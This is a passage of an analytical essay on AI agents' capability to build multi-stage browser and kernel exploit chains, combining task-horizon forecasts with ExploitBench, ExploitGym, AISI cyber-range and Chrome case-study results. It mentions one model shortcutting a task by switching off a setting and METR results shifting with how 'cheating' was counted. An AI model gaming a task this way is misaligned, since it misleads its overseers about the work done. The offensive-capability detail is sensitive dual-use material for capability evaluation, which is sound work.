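A low ratio means the agent fails some short tasks yet completes some very long ones. Ord pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce this pattern, even if the chance of a fatal mistake stayed constant within each task. For example, an agent might have a half-life of 64 hours on half its tasks and four hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 12 hours and its 80% horizon 2.7 hours, a ratio of 0.22. At least one of five tries at a 12-hour stage would succeed 74% of the time,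 compared with 97% if all the tasks were alike, because the agent would keep failing on the hard ones.

The ratio alone can't settle the question, because the same curve would appear if all tasks were equally hard but agents made most of their fatal mistakes early, before they understood the problem. In that case, retries would work as the formula assumes. The Opus 4.5 figure is also doubtful. Ord expected the wide gap to produce an unusually low $k$, but the estimate was close to those for other models. He found this puzzling and suspected noise.

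Repeated runs on the same flaw are more direct evidence. ExploitBench gave every model 123 runs, three for each flaw. If the flaw alone decided the outcome, a model would succeed on all three runs or none, so its successes would cover as few flaws as possible. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the successes would be spread over many more flaws. The table compares these two extremes with the actual results, using the run counts that Lee and Brumley report.

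| Model and result | Successful runs | Flaws if the flaw decides everything | Flaws observed | Flaws if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, outside the heap sandbox | 41 | 14 | 21 | 29 |
| Mythos Preview, primitives inside it | 99 | 33 | 35 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5, primitives inside it | 31 | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, primitives inside it | 24 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, primitives inside it | 21 | 7 | 10 | 18 |

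At the heap sandbox, Mythos Preview falls about halfway between the extremes. All the other results are closer to the left-hand extreme, so a model that failed on a flaw once usually failed on it again. There were only three runs per flaw, but the pattern holds in every row.

The second set of runs, with reminders, supports the same conclusion. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws without reminders and 16 with them. If success in one set had been unrelated to success in the other, the two together would have covered about 27 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report 21, so doubling the number of runs added three flaws instead of about nine.

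Retries work on flaws that a model can exploit at all. Across the 18 flaws on which Mythos Preview ran its own code without reminders, it typically succeeded in two of the three runs. A model with that success rate would fail three times in a row about once in 27. The true success rate is probably somewhat lower, because this group includes only flaws with at least one successful run.

The same contrast appears between generations of models on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved about 96% within four. Astra went from 88.0% in one attempt to 99.2% within four, so it could solve nearly all the tasks it had failed in one attempt when given four.

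Astra's results on longer work also give some support to the checkpoint argument. In Irregular's tests on ten long hacking scenarios, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average and at least once on nine of the ten. If it had always solved some scenarios and never solved the others, it would have succeeded on only about six. Ten scenarios are a small sample, but they are more like a full exploit chain than SRE-Bench is.

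These results are consistent with an agent failing every time on stages beyond its ability and only by chance on stages well within it. Retries would then be very effective against chance failures but would hardly help with stages the agent isn't able to do. A modest gain in ability could therefore sharply raise an agent's success rate on a whole chain if it brings the hardest stage within reach.

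Until then, an attacker can get more independent chances by trying a different flaw instead of retrying the same one. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, or 44%. If three of the 41 are picked at random, there is an 83% chance that it ran its own code on at least one of them. For an N-day chain, the attacker can find alternatives in public records of patched flaws. For a zero-day chain, the agent has to find several usable flaws for the same stage, and ExploitBench doesn't measure how long that takes.

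## Which parts of a chain need unbroken coherence?

Choosing the flaws and joining the stages require one consistent plan, but an agent doesn't have to hold that plan in its working memory. In the best-documented long run, the main agent repeatedly lost over 90% of its working record and still finished because it could reread its saved files. But that run covered only the page-process part of a browser chain, and an earlier model repeatedly lost track of what it was doing even with saved notes.

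The search for flaws needs the least coherence. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then gave each agent a different file to examine. Another agent checked their reports. About a thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000, and the run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50. The search counts as many short tasks by METR's definition, because a thousand people could each have read one file.

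### How one stage limits the next

A flaw that is easy to find may be useless for the rest of the chain. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash it could produce. The model caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds but took full control of only ten targets. It also found a flaw that let a virtual machine write to the memory of the computer running it, but couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit.

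An attacker who commits to an unsuitable flaw may not discover the problem until much later. The flaw determines what the first primitive can do, such as whether it can change memory or only read it, and therefore what the next stage must supply. All the flaws in the chain must also exist in the same version of the software, so one patch can break the whole chain.

Stages that work separately can also fail when combined. If two exploits run in the same process, the first may leave its memory in a different state from the one in which the developer tested the second. This is an argument from how programs work, not a measured effect. The closest observation about agents comes from Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces a test built on complete hacking scenarios. Models often did well on single tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but failed when they had to put tasks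 in sequence or fix errors they had caused.

Reliability is a property of the whole chain. If five stages each work 90% of the time and fail independently, the chain works 59% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require each stage to work about 98% of the time. Cheng and colleagues call stability critical for exploits that people buy and sell, because an attacker may get only one attempt. An agent can measure the chain's reliability only after joining the stages, by running the chain repeatedly. A run of 100 successes would suggest a failure rate below about 3%, while a poor result may force the agent to change one of the first stages.

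Agents can sometimes make the exploit itself more reliable. The known public exploits for one V8 flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of ExploitBench's designers had discussed the approach it used with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

Two stages depend less on each other when a security boundary separates them. Anyone developing an escape from the process sandbox can assume they already control the page process, as Mozilla's agents did. For its Pixel 10 chain, Google Project Zero likewise reused the first exploit and replaced the second. Apple's description of chains as fragile doesn't fit that case, although Apple was describing its own phones, which have different defences.

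### What backtracking costs

Suppose one pass through a chain takes $T$ hours of labour. With probability $b$, the pass ends in a failure that sends the work back to the start. The expected labour $E$ is then one pass plus, with probability $b$, the same expectation again:

$$E = T + bE, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{T}{1-b}$$

At $b = 0.8$, a 160-hour chain takes 800 hours on average, or five passes. About a third of projects would take even longer.

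Checkpoints limit how much work each failure destroys. If a failure costs $s$ hours of repeated work instead of a full pass, the expected labour becomes

$$E = T + \frac{b}{1-b}\,s$$

where $b/(1-b)$ is the average number of failures before a success. The table applies this to the 160-hour chain.

| Where a late failure sends the work | Hours repeated each time | Expected total at $b = 0.5$ | Expected total at $b = 0.8$ |
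|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 160 | 320 | 800 |
| The halfway point | 80 | 240 | 480 |
| The start of a final 16-hour stage | 16 | 176 | 224 |

Saved work helps most when the fault is in the last stage. If the agent chose the wrong flaw at the beginning, the later stages may be worthless, and the first row applies even if the agent saved them. The agent can limit this loss by testing early whether a flaw can support the rest of the chain. If a ten-hour trial exposed every bad choice, the expected total at $b = 0.8$ would be only 200 hours.

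The formula also assumes that the agent learns nothing from its failures. Suppose there are five candidate flaws and only one leads to a working chain. An agent that forgets which ones it has tried has an 80% chance of picking a wrong one on every pass, so it needs five passes on average. An agent that keeps a list, which could be a few lines in a file, never repeats a failure and needs three passes on average. This cuts the expected labour from 800 hours to 480.

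Expected labour can also exceed the task horizon an agent needs. Each pass in this example takes 160 hours, and five agents could try the five flaws at the same time. Backtracking increases the total work in a project and the hours an expert would report for it, but doesn't make any single pass longer.

### Who joined the stages in Anthropic's browser chain

It is unclear who joined the stages of Anthropic's four-flaw browser chain. If the model did, the chain is good early evidence that an agent can join stages. In their summary, Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview wrote the exploit, chaining four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

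Their detailed section describes a different division of work between the model and the researchers. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found the read and write primitives and combined them into an initial exploit without help. Anthropic's researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity". In one case, the resulting exploit let a website read another site's data. In another, they added a sandbox escape and an operating system exploit, so an attacker could write directly to the kernel when someone visited a web page. This second case is probably the four-flaw chain, although the section doesn't give the number of flaws. A later passage matches the earlier account, listing a browser exploit with a sandbox escape among those the model wrote autonomously.

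These accounts are consistent with the model doing everything after the researchers asked it to go further, but equally consistent with the researchers choosing the additional flaws or fixing the connections between stages, which is the work in dispute. The detailed section doesn't include the hours, prompts or corrections involved in the collaboration. The safest interpretation is that the model completed the stages inside the page process alone and that the rest was joint work.

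Other results are clearer, such as Mythos Preview's Linux chains and the chain GPT-6 Astra used to escape a browser's process sandbox without technical help.

A late setback also lengthened Astra's run. Adapting the exploit to the public browser's defences added 12 hours to the first 29, so most of the earlier work was evidently still usable. But it was people who spotted the missing defences, and to do so they had to compare the finished chain with its intended target, which no test of a single stage would have done.

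### Two Chrome runs a few months apart

Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) shows how an agent loses coherence. In April, Pedhapati asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack an outdated copy of Chrome through publicly known flaws. Across 22 sessions, the model tried 27 approaches that failed. Pedhapati spent about 20 hours noticing when it was stuck, ending hopeless sessions and redirecting it, but he didn't teach it exploitation or use the debugger himself.

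He also made the choices that matter most for backtracking. After many wasted sessions, he directed the model to a flaw it had already explored without realising it was the easier option. He also picked the second flaw, which was used to escape V8's heap sandbox. He valued his efforts at $4,000, which implies a rate of $200 an hour. At that rate, his help cost nearly twice as much as the model.

In long conversations, Opus 4.6 forgot what it had tried and went back to approaches that had already failed, which Pedhapati called "context collapse". It guessed at facts it could have checked, and it usually didn't recover once it got stuck. At one point it made the task easy by changing a setting instead of solving the problem.

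With 27 failures before one success, $b$ is about 0.96. If each failure had come at the end of a full pass, the project would have taken 28 times the work of a single pass. It took a week, so most failures must have come much earlier. The failed approaches still used most of the tokens.

About three months later, Pedhapati gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra a much newer version of Chrome and asked it to search V8's security fixes for flaws it could exploit. He set three stages in advance: build primitives inside the heap sandbox, escape the sandbox, and run code.

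| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | A week | Three days |
| Tokens | 2.33 billion | 2.10 billion |
| Cost of the model | $2,283 | $1,597 |
| Human help | About 20 hours | "Limited nudges" |
| How the work was divided | 22 sessions | A main agent and 74 sub-agents |
| Long working records | Lost track of earlier attempts | 33 compactions of the main agent's record, 70 in all |
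| Process sandbox | Switched off | No step against it |

Sol Ultra succeeded with a similar number of tokens to the other run, but it organised the work differently. The main agent gave its sub-agents broad jobs, such as developing an entire memory-reading primitive, and they produced about two thirds of the generated text. The main agent increasingly planned, rejected wrong results and joined the parts that passed its checks.

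The main agent's working memory was small for a project of that size. A typical compaction cut it from about 263,000 tokens to 19,000, or roughly 14,000 English words. Pedhapati thinks the summary only had to preserve an overview, because the agents had saved the details in reports, test programs, logs and code. He also found that Sol Ultra usually abandoned an idea once the evidence turned against it, whereas earlier models kept pursuing one promising idea indefinitely.

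The comparison uses one run per model, on different versions of Chrome and with different flaws. Pedhapati had learned from the first attempt, and the "limited nudges" are not given in hours, so they can't be compared directly with the earlier 20 hours. His company sells security reviews and is working with OpenAI, which makes the more successful model.

Neither exploit was a full browser chain. The steps Pedhapati lists for Sol Ultra's exploit include none against the process sandbox, though he calls the result a "full Chrome chain". The exploit ended by opening the Calculator app, which the sandbox would normally prevent, so the sandbox was presumably off in this run too. The result is still relevant because the stages inside the page process share memory and should depend on each other more than stages elsewhere in the chain. But it doesn't show whether an agent can keep its plan coherent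 while connecting those stages to a sandbox escape.

Pedhapati also tried Sol's medium setting and xAI's Grok 4.5. Both located some memory outside the heap sandbox but couldn't read and write there freely, and he stopped them because they were making no progress. Each had used less than a quarter of Sol Ultra's tokens and might have got further with more. The medium setting, however, was already repeating failed approaches.

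### Long attacks on simulated networks

Simulated networks give a better idea of how often agents can complete long dependent sequences, because researchers run each model several times. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal data from a protected database. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens with context compaction, so the longest attacks already depended on summaries of earlier context.

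Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that the open model Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

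In a long sequence, a small change in reliability at each step has a large effect on the completion rate. If every step were equally hard, finishing three times in ten would require a 96.3% chance of success per step, and finishing six times in ten would require 98.4%. The newer Mythos Preview would then have doubled its completion rate by failing a little less than half as often at each step.

The steps probably aren't equally hard, though. If they were, the first version of Mythos Preview would have completed about 18 on average and Kimi K3 about 12. They completed 22 and 17, so they failed later than equally hard steps would predict. On METR's software tasks, failure instead became less likely as a task went on. The later steps of the range may be harder, agents may lose track of the plan as the attack continues, or they may run out of tokens. AISI cautions that the record of a stalled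 attack doesn't show whether the agent lacked skill at one step or couldn't sustain a long plan. With only ten attempts per model, chance could also explain part of the pattern.

A long plan is easier to keep when attacking a network than when building an exploit. A stolen password usually still works after the next step fails, while a failed exploit often crashes the program and erases what the earlier stages had prepared. In The Last Ones, AISI also planted the weaknesses and gave the agent network access at the start. No defenders responded, and setting off an alert carried no penalty.

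AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The median times were 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.

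Unlike ExploitBench, Zero Energy gave the agents no intermediate goals. Their only goal was to obtain an administrator's credentials for the research network. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned from different systems. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. An attack on an unfamiliar phone component would require the same ability.

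A mistake in the router's settings made the attack easier than AISI intended. Agents could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, which removed some of the dependent steps. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and nobody was monitoring the network for intruders.

Irregular has also become more positive about models' ability to carry out long sequences. Its *Introducing SOLVE+*, written after *CyScenarioBench*, describes models that can now chain single tasks into full operations, and gives the example of a group of agents that sustained an intrusion for several days. Irregular's earlier observation about sequencing probably describes older models better than the strongest current ones.

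### Where an agent can keep the plan

Files can hold nearly everything an agent learns while building an exploit, including which flaws it has tried, what each primitive does and how to rerun each test. Sol Ultra's run suggests that a capable model can use these records to resume its work after losing most of its working memory. An agent may not need such records for a single stage. Pedhapati points out that Mythos Preview ranked first on ExploitBench with the benchmark's own scaffold, which had neither compaction nor sub-agents.

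A model can have records and still use them badly. Pedhapati saved progress between sessions in the Opus 4.6 run too, and the model still returned to dead ends. The improvement between his two runs probably came more from the model than from the storage, though comparing them can't prove it. A cleaner experiment would run one model on the same target with and without its saved files and count how often it repeated a failed approach.

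Sub-agents add another risk, because a wrong finding from one can become a false assumption for the main agent and derail the whole investigation. Pedhapati therefore used the same strong model for all the sub-agents. If a sub-agent reports that a primitive works, the main agent can check by running it, but it may have nothing to run if the report is that a flaw is a dead end. A mistake there can close off the only workable route. Opus 4.6 came close to this when it failed to recognise the flaw that eventually worked.

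A fairly small set of decisions can't be divided up. An agent or person with the whole chain in view has to decide which flaws to pursue, when to abandon one, and whether the stages still fit together and match the real target. For Sol Ultra, a 19,000-token summary and a folder of files gave a wide enough view for three days of work inside the page process. Astra's browser chain, also built with sub-agents, suggests that the same approach can extend across the process sandbox.

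## Have task horizons predicted exploit results, and what dates do they give?

Extrapolating task horizons gives dates between September 2026 and December 2028 for week-long exploit work, depending on the starting horizon and the success rate required. The first exploits of that size came sooner, in April 2026. That alone doesn't refute the trend, because agents complete some long tasks well before they can complete half of them. It is harder to explain why two models with nearly indistinguishable results on AISI's long tasks got very different results on hardened browser code.

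### From a horizon to a date

If a horizon of $H$ hours doubles every $D$ months, it reaches $H \cdot 2^{m/D}$ hours after $m$ months. Setting this equal to a target of $T$ hours and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = D \log_2\frac{T}{H}$$

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours on hacking tasks in the Lyptus study, according to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, which summarizes a newsletter's coverage of the study. The horizon would have to double 3.6 times to reach 40 hours. At the study's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, that would happen in November 2027, 21 months after the model's release. Two more doublings would bring the horizon to 160 hours in October 2028.

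METR estimated the same model's time horizon on software tasks at about 12 hours. If that horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 40 hours in September 2026 and 160 hours in May 2027. Four months is close to the doubling time of 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154) that *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimated by fitting METR's results since 2023.

The table extends both series. The 40- and 160-hour targets fall within the estimated range for one stage, and the 1,000-hour target falls within the estimated range for a whole chain. The 80% rows assume that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

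| Starting point in February 2026 | Doubling time | 40 hours | 160 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, 50% success, 2M tokens: 3.2 hours | 5.7 months | Nov 2027 | Oct 2028 | Jan 2030 |
| Cyber, 50% success, 10M tokens: 10.5 hours | 5.7 months | Jan 2027 | Dec 2027 | Mar 2029 |
| Cyber, 80% success, 2M tokens: 0.64 hours | 5.7 months | Dec 2028 | Nov 2029 | Feb 2031 |
| Software, 50% success: 12 hours | 4 months | Sep 2026 | May 2027 | Apr 2028 |
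| Software, 80% success: 2.4 hours | 4 months | Jun 2027 | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 |

Changing the starting horizon shifts every date in a table row by the same amount. The larger token budget makes the cyber dates about ten months earlier. Requiring 80% success delays the cyber dates by 13 months and the software dates by about nine.

The labour estimate for a chain built from new flaws ranges from 750 to 2,000 hours, which is only 1.4 doublings and moves the predicted date by six to eight months. Errors in the doubling time matter more as the target gets longer. The software horizon must double 6.4 times to reach 1,000 hours, so adding one month to the doubling time delays the predicted date by more than six months.

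The starting horizons are uncertain too. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With a four-month doubling time, that interval alone puts the 160-hour date between July 2026 and October 2027. The Lyptus figure may also be a high starting point, since Opus 4.6 was above both of the study's trend lines.

Projecting from a fitted line instead of the newest model gives later dates. Malo and colleagues used a line fitted to METR's data, which implies a horizon of about 8 hours in February 2026, compared with the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. Their line reaches a 40-hour week around December 2026 and a 167-hour month around September 2027. The slower trend since 2019 reaches those horizons in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the two trends reach a month's work in September 2028 and August 2030.

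Revisions to the growth rate can move these dates by years. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks. Starting from that level, horizons would reach 40 hours in July 2030 if they double every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, but in July 2028 if they double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated three months later. AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and Malo and colleagues call their dates an extrapolation.

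### The trend against later results

Earlier trends in task horizons predicted progress too late. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the horizons of the leading models released before February 2025, then compared it with the eight leading models METR measured afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction. If the earlier doubling time was seven months, a forecaster relying on it would have predicted this progress about 13 months too late.

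Forecasts that assumed faster-than-exponential growth, by contrast, were too early. On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. A commenter there contrasted the 25 minutes with the scenario *AI 2027*, whose faster-than-exponential curve showed four hours by the end of that year. In November, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, although its 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's. Mythos Preview then reached 3.1 hours in April 2026, still short of the scenario's figure for the end of 2025. However, extrapolating from the two 2025 figures for the 80% horizon would have shown almost no growth.

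Models soon outperformed the cyber trend too. Extending the Lyptus figures from February to April gives a horizon of about four hours. With a typical slope, a model at that level would complete a ten-hour task about a third of the time. But with a similar token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. The two studies use different tasks, and six is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain results that far above the trend.

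Results on AISI's contest puzzles show a similar pattern. AISI reported that no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them a year later. At 4.7 months per doubling, a year of progress multiplies the odds of success by about 4.6, so the best models of a year earlier should have solved more than a third, rather than none. The newer models in this comparison had token budgets up to 20 times larger, which may explain part of the difference.

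#### The April exploits

In April 2026, Anthropic reported exploits that expert penetration testers thought would have taken them weeks. If "weeks" means at least 80 hours, the software series reaches that length in January 2027 and the cyber series in April 2028. Anthropic's report came nine months before the first date and two years before the second.

Those dates are for 50% success, however, and Anthropic needed only some attempts to work. METR's curve gives a rough idea of how early the first successes should come. From Claude Opus 4.5's horizons of 289 and 27 minutes, the slope is

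$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)} \approx 0.41$$

A 40-hour task is 2,400 minutes, so the predicted chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(0.41 \times \log_2(2400/289)\right)} \approx 22\%$$

A model with a horizon under five hours would therefore complete a week-long (40-hour) task more than a fifth of the time. This estimate extrapolates beyond the data, because METR has few tasks longer than 16 hours and none near 40. Hamilton's curve, drawn through the same two points, gives 15%, and Ord's original constant failure rate gives 0.3%. Which curve is right therefore greatly affects how surprising an early exploit would be.

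Using Malo and colleagues' figures of 17.4 and 3.1 hours, the same calculation gives Mythos Preview, the model behind the April exploits, a predicted 34% chance of success on a 40-hour task and 14% on a 160-hour task. A company that tried the model on 50 flaws, each needing 160 hours of human work, would expect about seven exploits. It could truthfully report that the model had done weeks of expert work, even though the model had failed on the other 43 flaws.

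More generally, the date when an agent's success rate reaches $p$ comes before the 50% date by

$$\frac{D}{\beta}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a 10% success rate and a slope of 0.6, this is 15 months with the software doubling time and 21 months with the cyber one. The software series therefore implies a 10% success rate on 160-hour tasks by February 2026, and the cyber series implies the same rate on 40-hour tasks by then. The April exploits fit both series if the curve holds for tasks that long.

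Some results would count against these predictions. With the same slope, the first GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, would complete a 40-hour task 0.4% of the time. If it had built an exploit that takes a person 40 hours, that would have been strong evidence against the trend.

Isolated successes also occur in ordinary programming before the horizon would predict them. Also in April 2026, METR published early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode, with a title describing them as evidence that AI "can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". The best software horizon at the time was well under a week.

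A model that succeeds 14% of the time on average can also succeed almost every time on particular flaws. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all had the same result in 83% of cases. If each attempt were an independent draw from METR's curve, this would happen about 60% of the time. An attacker with a flaw the model can exploit may therefore succeed on most attempts, long before the model can exploit half of similar flaws.

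#### The first complete chain

GPT-6 Astra's browser chain, which OpenAI reported in September 2026, is a stricter test because the flaws were undiscovered when the work began. A human would need an estimated 750 to 2,000 hours to build that kind of chain, although Astra's stopped short of controlling the operating system. For that month, the software series gives a horizon of 40 hours and about a 6% chance of success on a 1,000-hour task, while the cyber series gives a chance of a little over 1%. The two series don't reach a 50% chance on a 1,000-hour task until April 2028 and January 2030, respectively.

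We can't tell from one success which figure is closer, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of failed runs. Astra also had more favourable conditions, since METR limits tokens and time, while OpenAI ran up to 64 sub-agents for 41 hours. The larger effort would raise the chance of success, as ten million tokens did in the Lyptus study, but no one has measured a horizon for a run as large as OpenAI's.

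### The trend across models

A horizon should also predict which of two models writes more exploits. ExploitBench offers a first check. Mythos Preview ran its own code in roughly 30% of its runs on known V8 flaws. METR's curve predicts that success rate for Mythos Preview on tasks of about 50 hours, which is within the estimated range for one stage. Lee and Brumley report that Google's bounty for a working exploit of this kind is $10,000, enough to pay for 50 hours at $200 an hour. The bounty doesn't measure how long the work takes, but neither it nor the success rate suggests that METR's scale is wildly wrong for Mythos Preview.

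The same reasoning fails for GPT-5.5. METR's tracker lists no horizon for that model, but it nearly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's longest tasks. If the two had similar horizons, GPT-5.5 should have executed its own code in about 37 of its 123 ExploitBench runs, but it never did so in the main test.

The gap was much smaller on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. With a typical slope of 0.6, each doubling of the task horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. At that rate, the ExploitGym results are half a doubling apart. The ExploitBench results are nearly six doublings apart, even if GPT-5.5 gets credit for the one flaw it exploited with OpenAI's own scaffold.

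Much of this disagreement comes from the V8 heap sandbox, which was on in ExploitBench but off in ExploitGym's main runs. When Wang and colleagues turned on V8's defences, Mythos Preview exploited 17 V8 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited three, a gap of about three doublings. The models' results on AISI's long tasks did not suggest that one would be so much better at getting past these defences.

Results also depend on how a test limits effort. Lee and Brumley, who capped turns, object to time limits like ExploitGym's because they penalise models that run slowly. They point to a roughly eightfold spread in turns on that test. Wang and colleagues report averages ranging from 54 model calls per task for Claude Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 also tended to give up early, so the spread reflects persistence as well as speed.

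Only seven models in the tests discussed so far have both a METR measurement and a score on one of the three main exploit tests. The ExploitBench column shows how many flaws each model exploited to run its own code, except for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose figure is an average score across abilities.

| Model | METR 50% horizon | QuickJS, of 6 scenarios | ExploitGym, of 898 flaws | ExploitBench, of 41 flaws |
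|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (5.3 on the January 2026 suite) | 4 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours | 6 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | – | 15 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under 17.4 hours | – | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Under 17.4 hours | – | 54 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to over 270 hours | – | – | 78.5% average score |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.4 hours | – | 157 | 18 |

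The upper limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 comes from Malo and colleagues, who give 17.4 hours as the longest estimate in METR's series. METR considers its estimates reliable only up to 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's range is wide because METR (2026) got very different results depending on how it treated cheating.

With so few models, a correlation would mean little. Of the two models with specific horizons on the same large test, Mythos Preview has a longer horizon than Opus 4.6 and, as expected, a higher ExploitGym score. But its horizon is only half a doubling longer, while its score is about four doublings higher. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon were five hours, the bottom of METR's interval, the horizons would differ by less than two doublings.

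Someone who knew only the published horizons would have expected a modest gain in exploit writing, but the gain was tenfold. Part of this mismatch may come from METR's measurement limit, which could be hiding a much longer horizon for Mythos Preview. AISI's results support this explanation, since Mythos Preview also far exceeded the cyber trend. Mythos Preview may instead have improved more at exploitation than at software work in general. Testing both models on the same longer tasks could distinguish between these explanations.

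### What could break the transfer

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the best available guide to whether a software trend carries over to other work. It estimates horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores and approximate human completion times. Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involve using a computer's screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

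If two horizons grow at the same rate, the shorter one trails the longer by a fixed delay. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or 23 months at four months per doubling, which agrees with METR's remark that computer use was about two years behind. For Opus 4.6, the gap between METR's 12-hour horizon and the Lyptus study's 3.2-hour horizon is just under two doublings, or about eight months. The delay for browser exploits could be longer or shorter, since the Lyptus figure covers many kinds of hacking tasks.

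#### The choice of tasks

The horizon for a field depends on which tasks researchers choose to represent it. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* notes that people complete about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI systems could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. Exploit tasks vary in a similar way, from reading a patch to arranging memory that other programs keep changing.

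Poor tools can also make a model look less capable than it is. OSWorld traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so more accurate clicking could have raised the task horizon without a more capable model. Similarly, an exploit agent's scores could jump when someone fixed a poor debugger, and a trend fitted to earlier scores wouldn't predict the jump.

Benchmarks may also be more common in areas where progress is about to be fast. METR thinks researchers may publish a benchmark when they expect models to improve on it soon. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both appeared in 2026, just as models began to write exploits for real software, so scores on them may rise faster than models' success at exploit work in general.

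#### Automatic scoring

METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work because they are cheap to run and score, which makes it easier to train models on them. In follow-up work on software, METR reported that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

A program can check whether a single exploit works, so a trend based on automatically scored tasks may transfer better to exploits than to most office work. Newsroom America's account of METR's November 2026 update cites MIT Technology Review's view that the central question is how far progress on such checkable tasks carries over to tasks that are harder to measure. In an exploit chain, that question applies mainly to choosing which flaws to use.

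#### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The extrapolation works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. METR checked this by measuring how much the odds of failure rise when a task doubles in length. If the odds rose by a factor of less than 1.28 for most models, METR considered a horizon on that benchmark meaningless and left the benchmark out of its main analysis.

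Video questions failed this check because accuracy fell only modestly as videos got longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slope would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of the model's ability. METR suspects that questions about longer videos don't take more steps to answer. To test whether irrelevant footage was the cause, METR ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions with the relevant segments marked. The length of those segments barely affected accuracy either.

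Price was also a poor measure of difficulty. In a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. METR found this surprising because the jobs seemed similar to its own tasks, on which the time a human needs predicts success. So even if exploit tasks resemble METR's, human time may not predict whether agents succeed at them.

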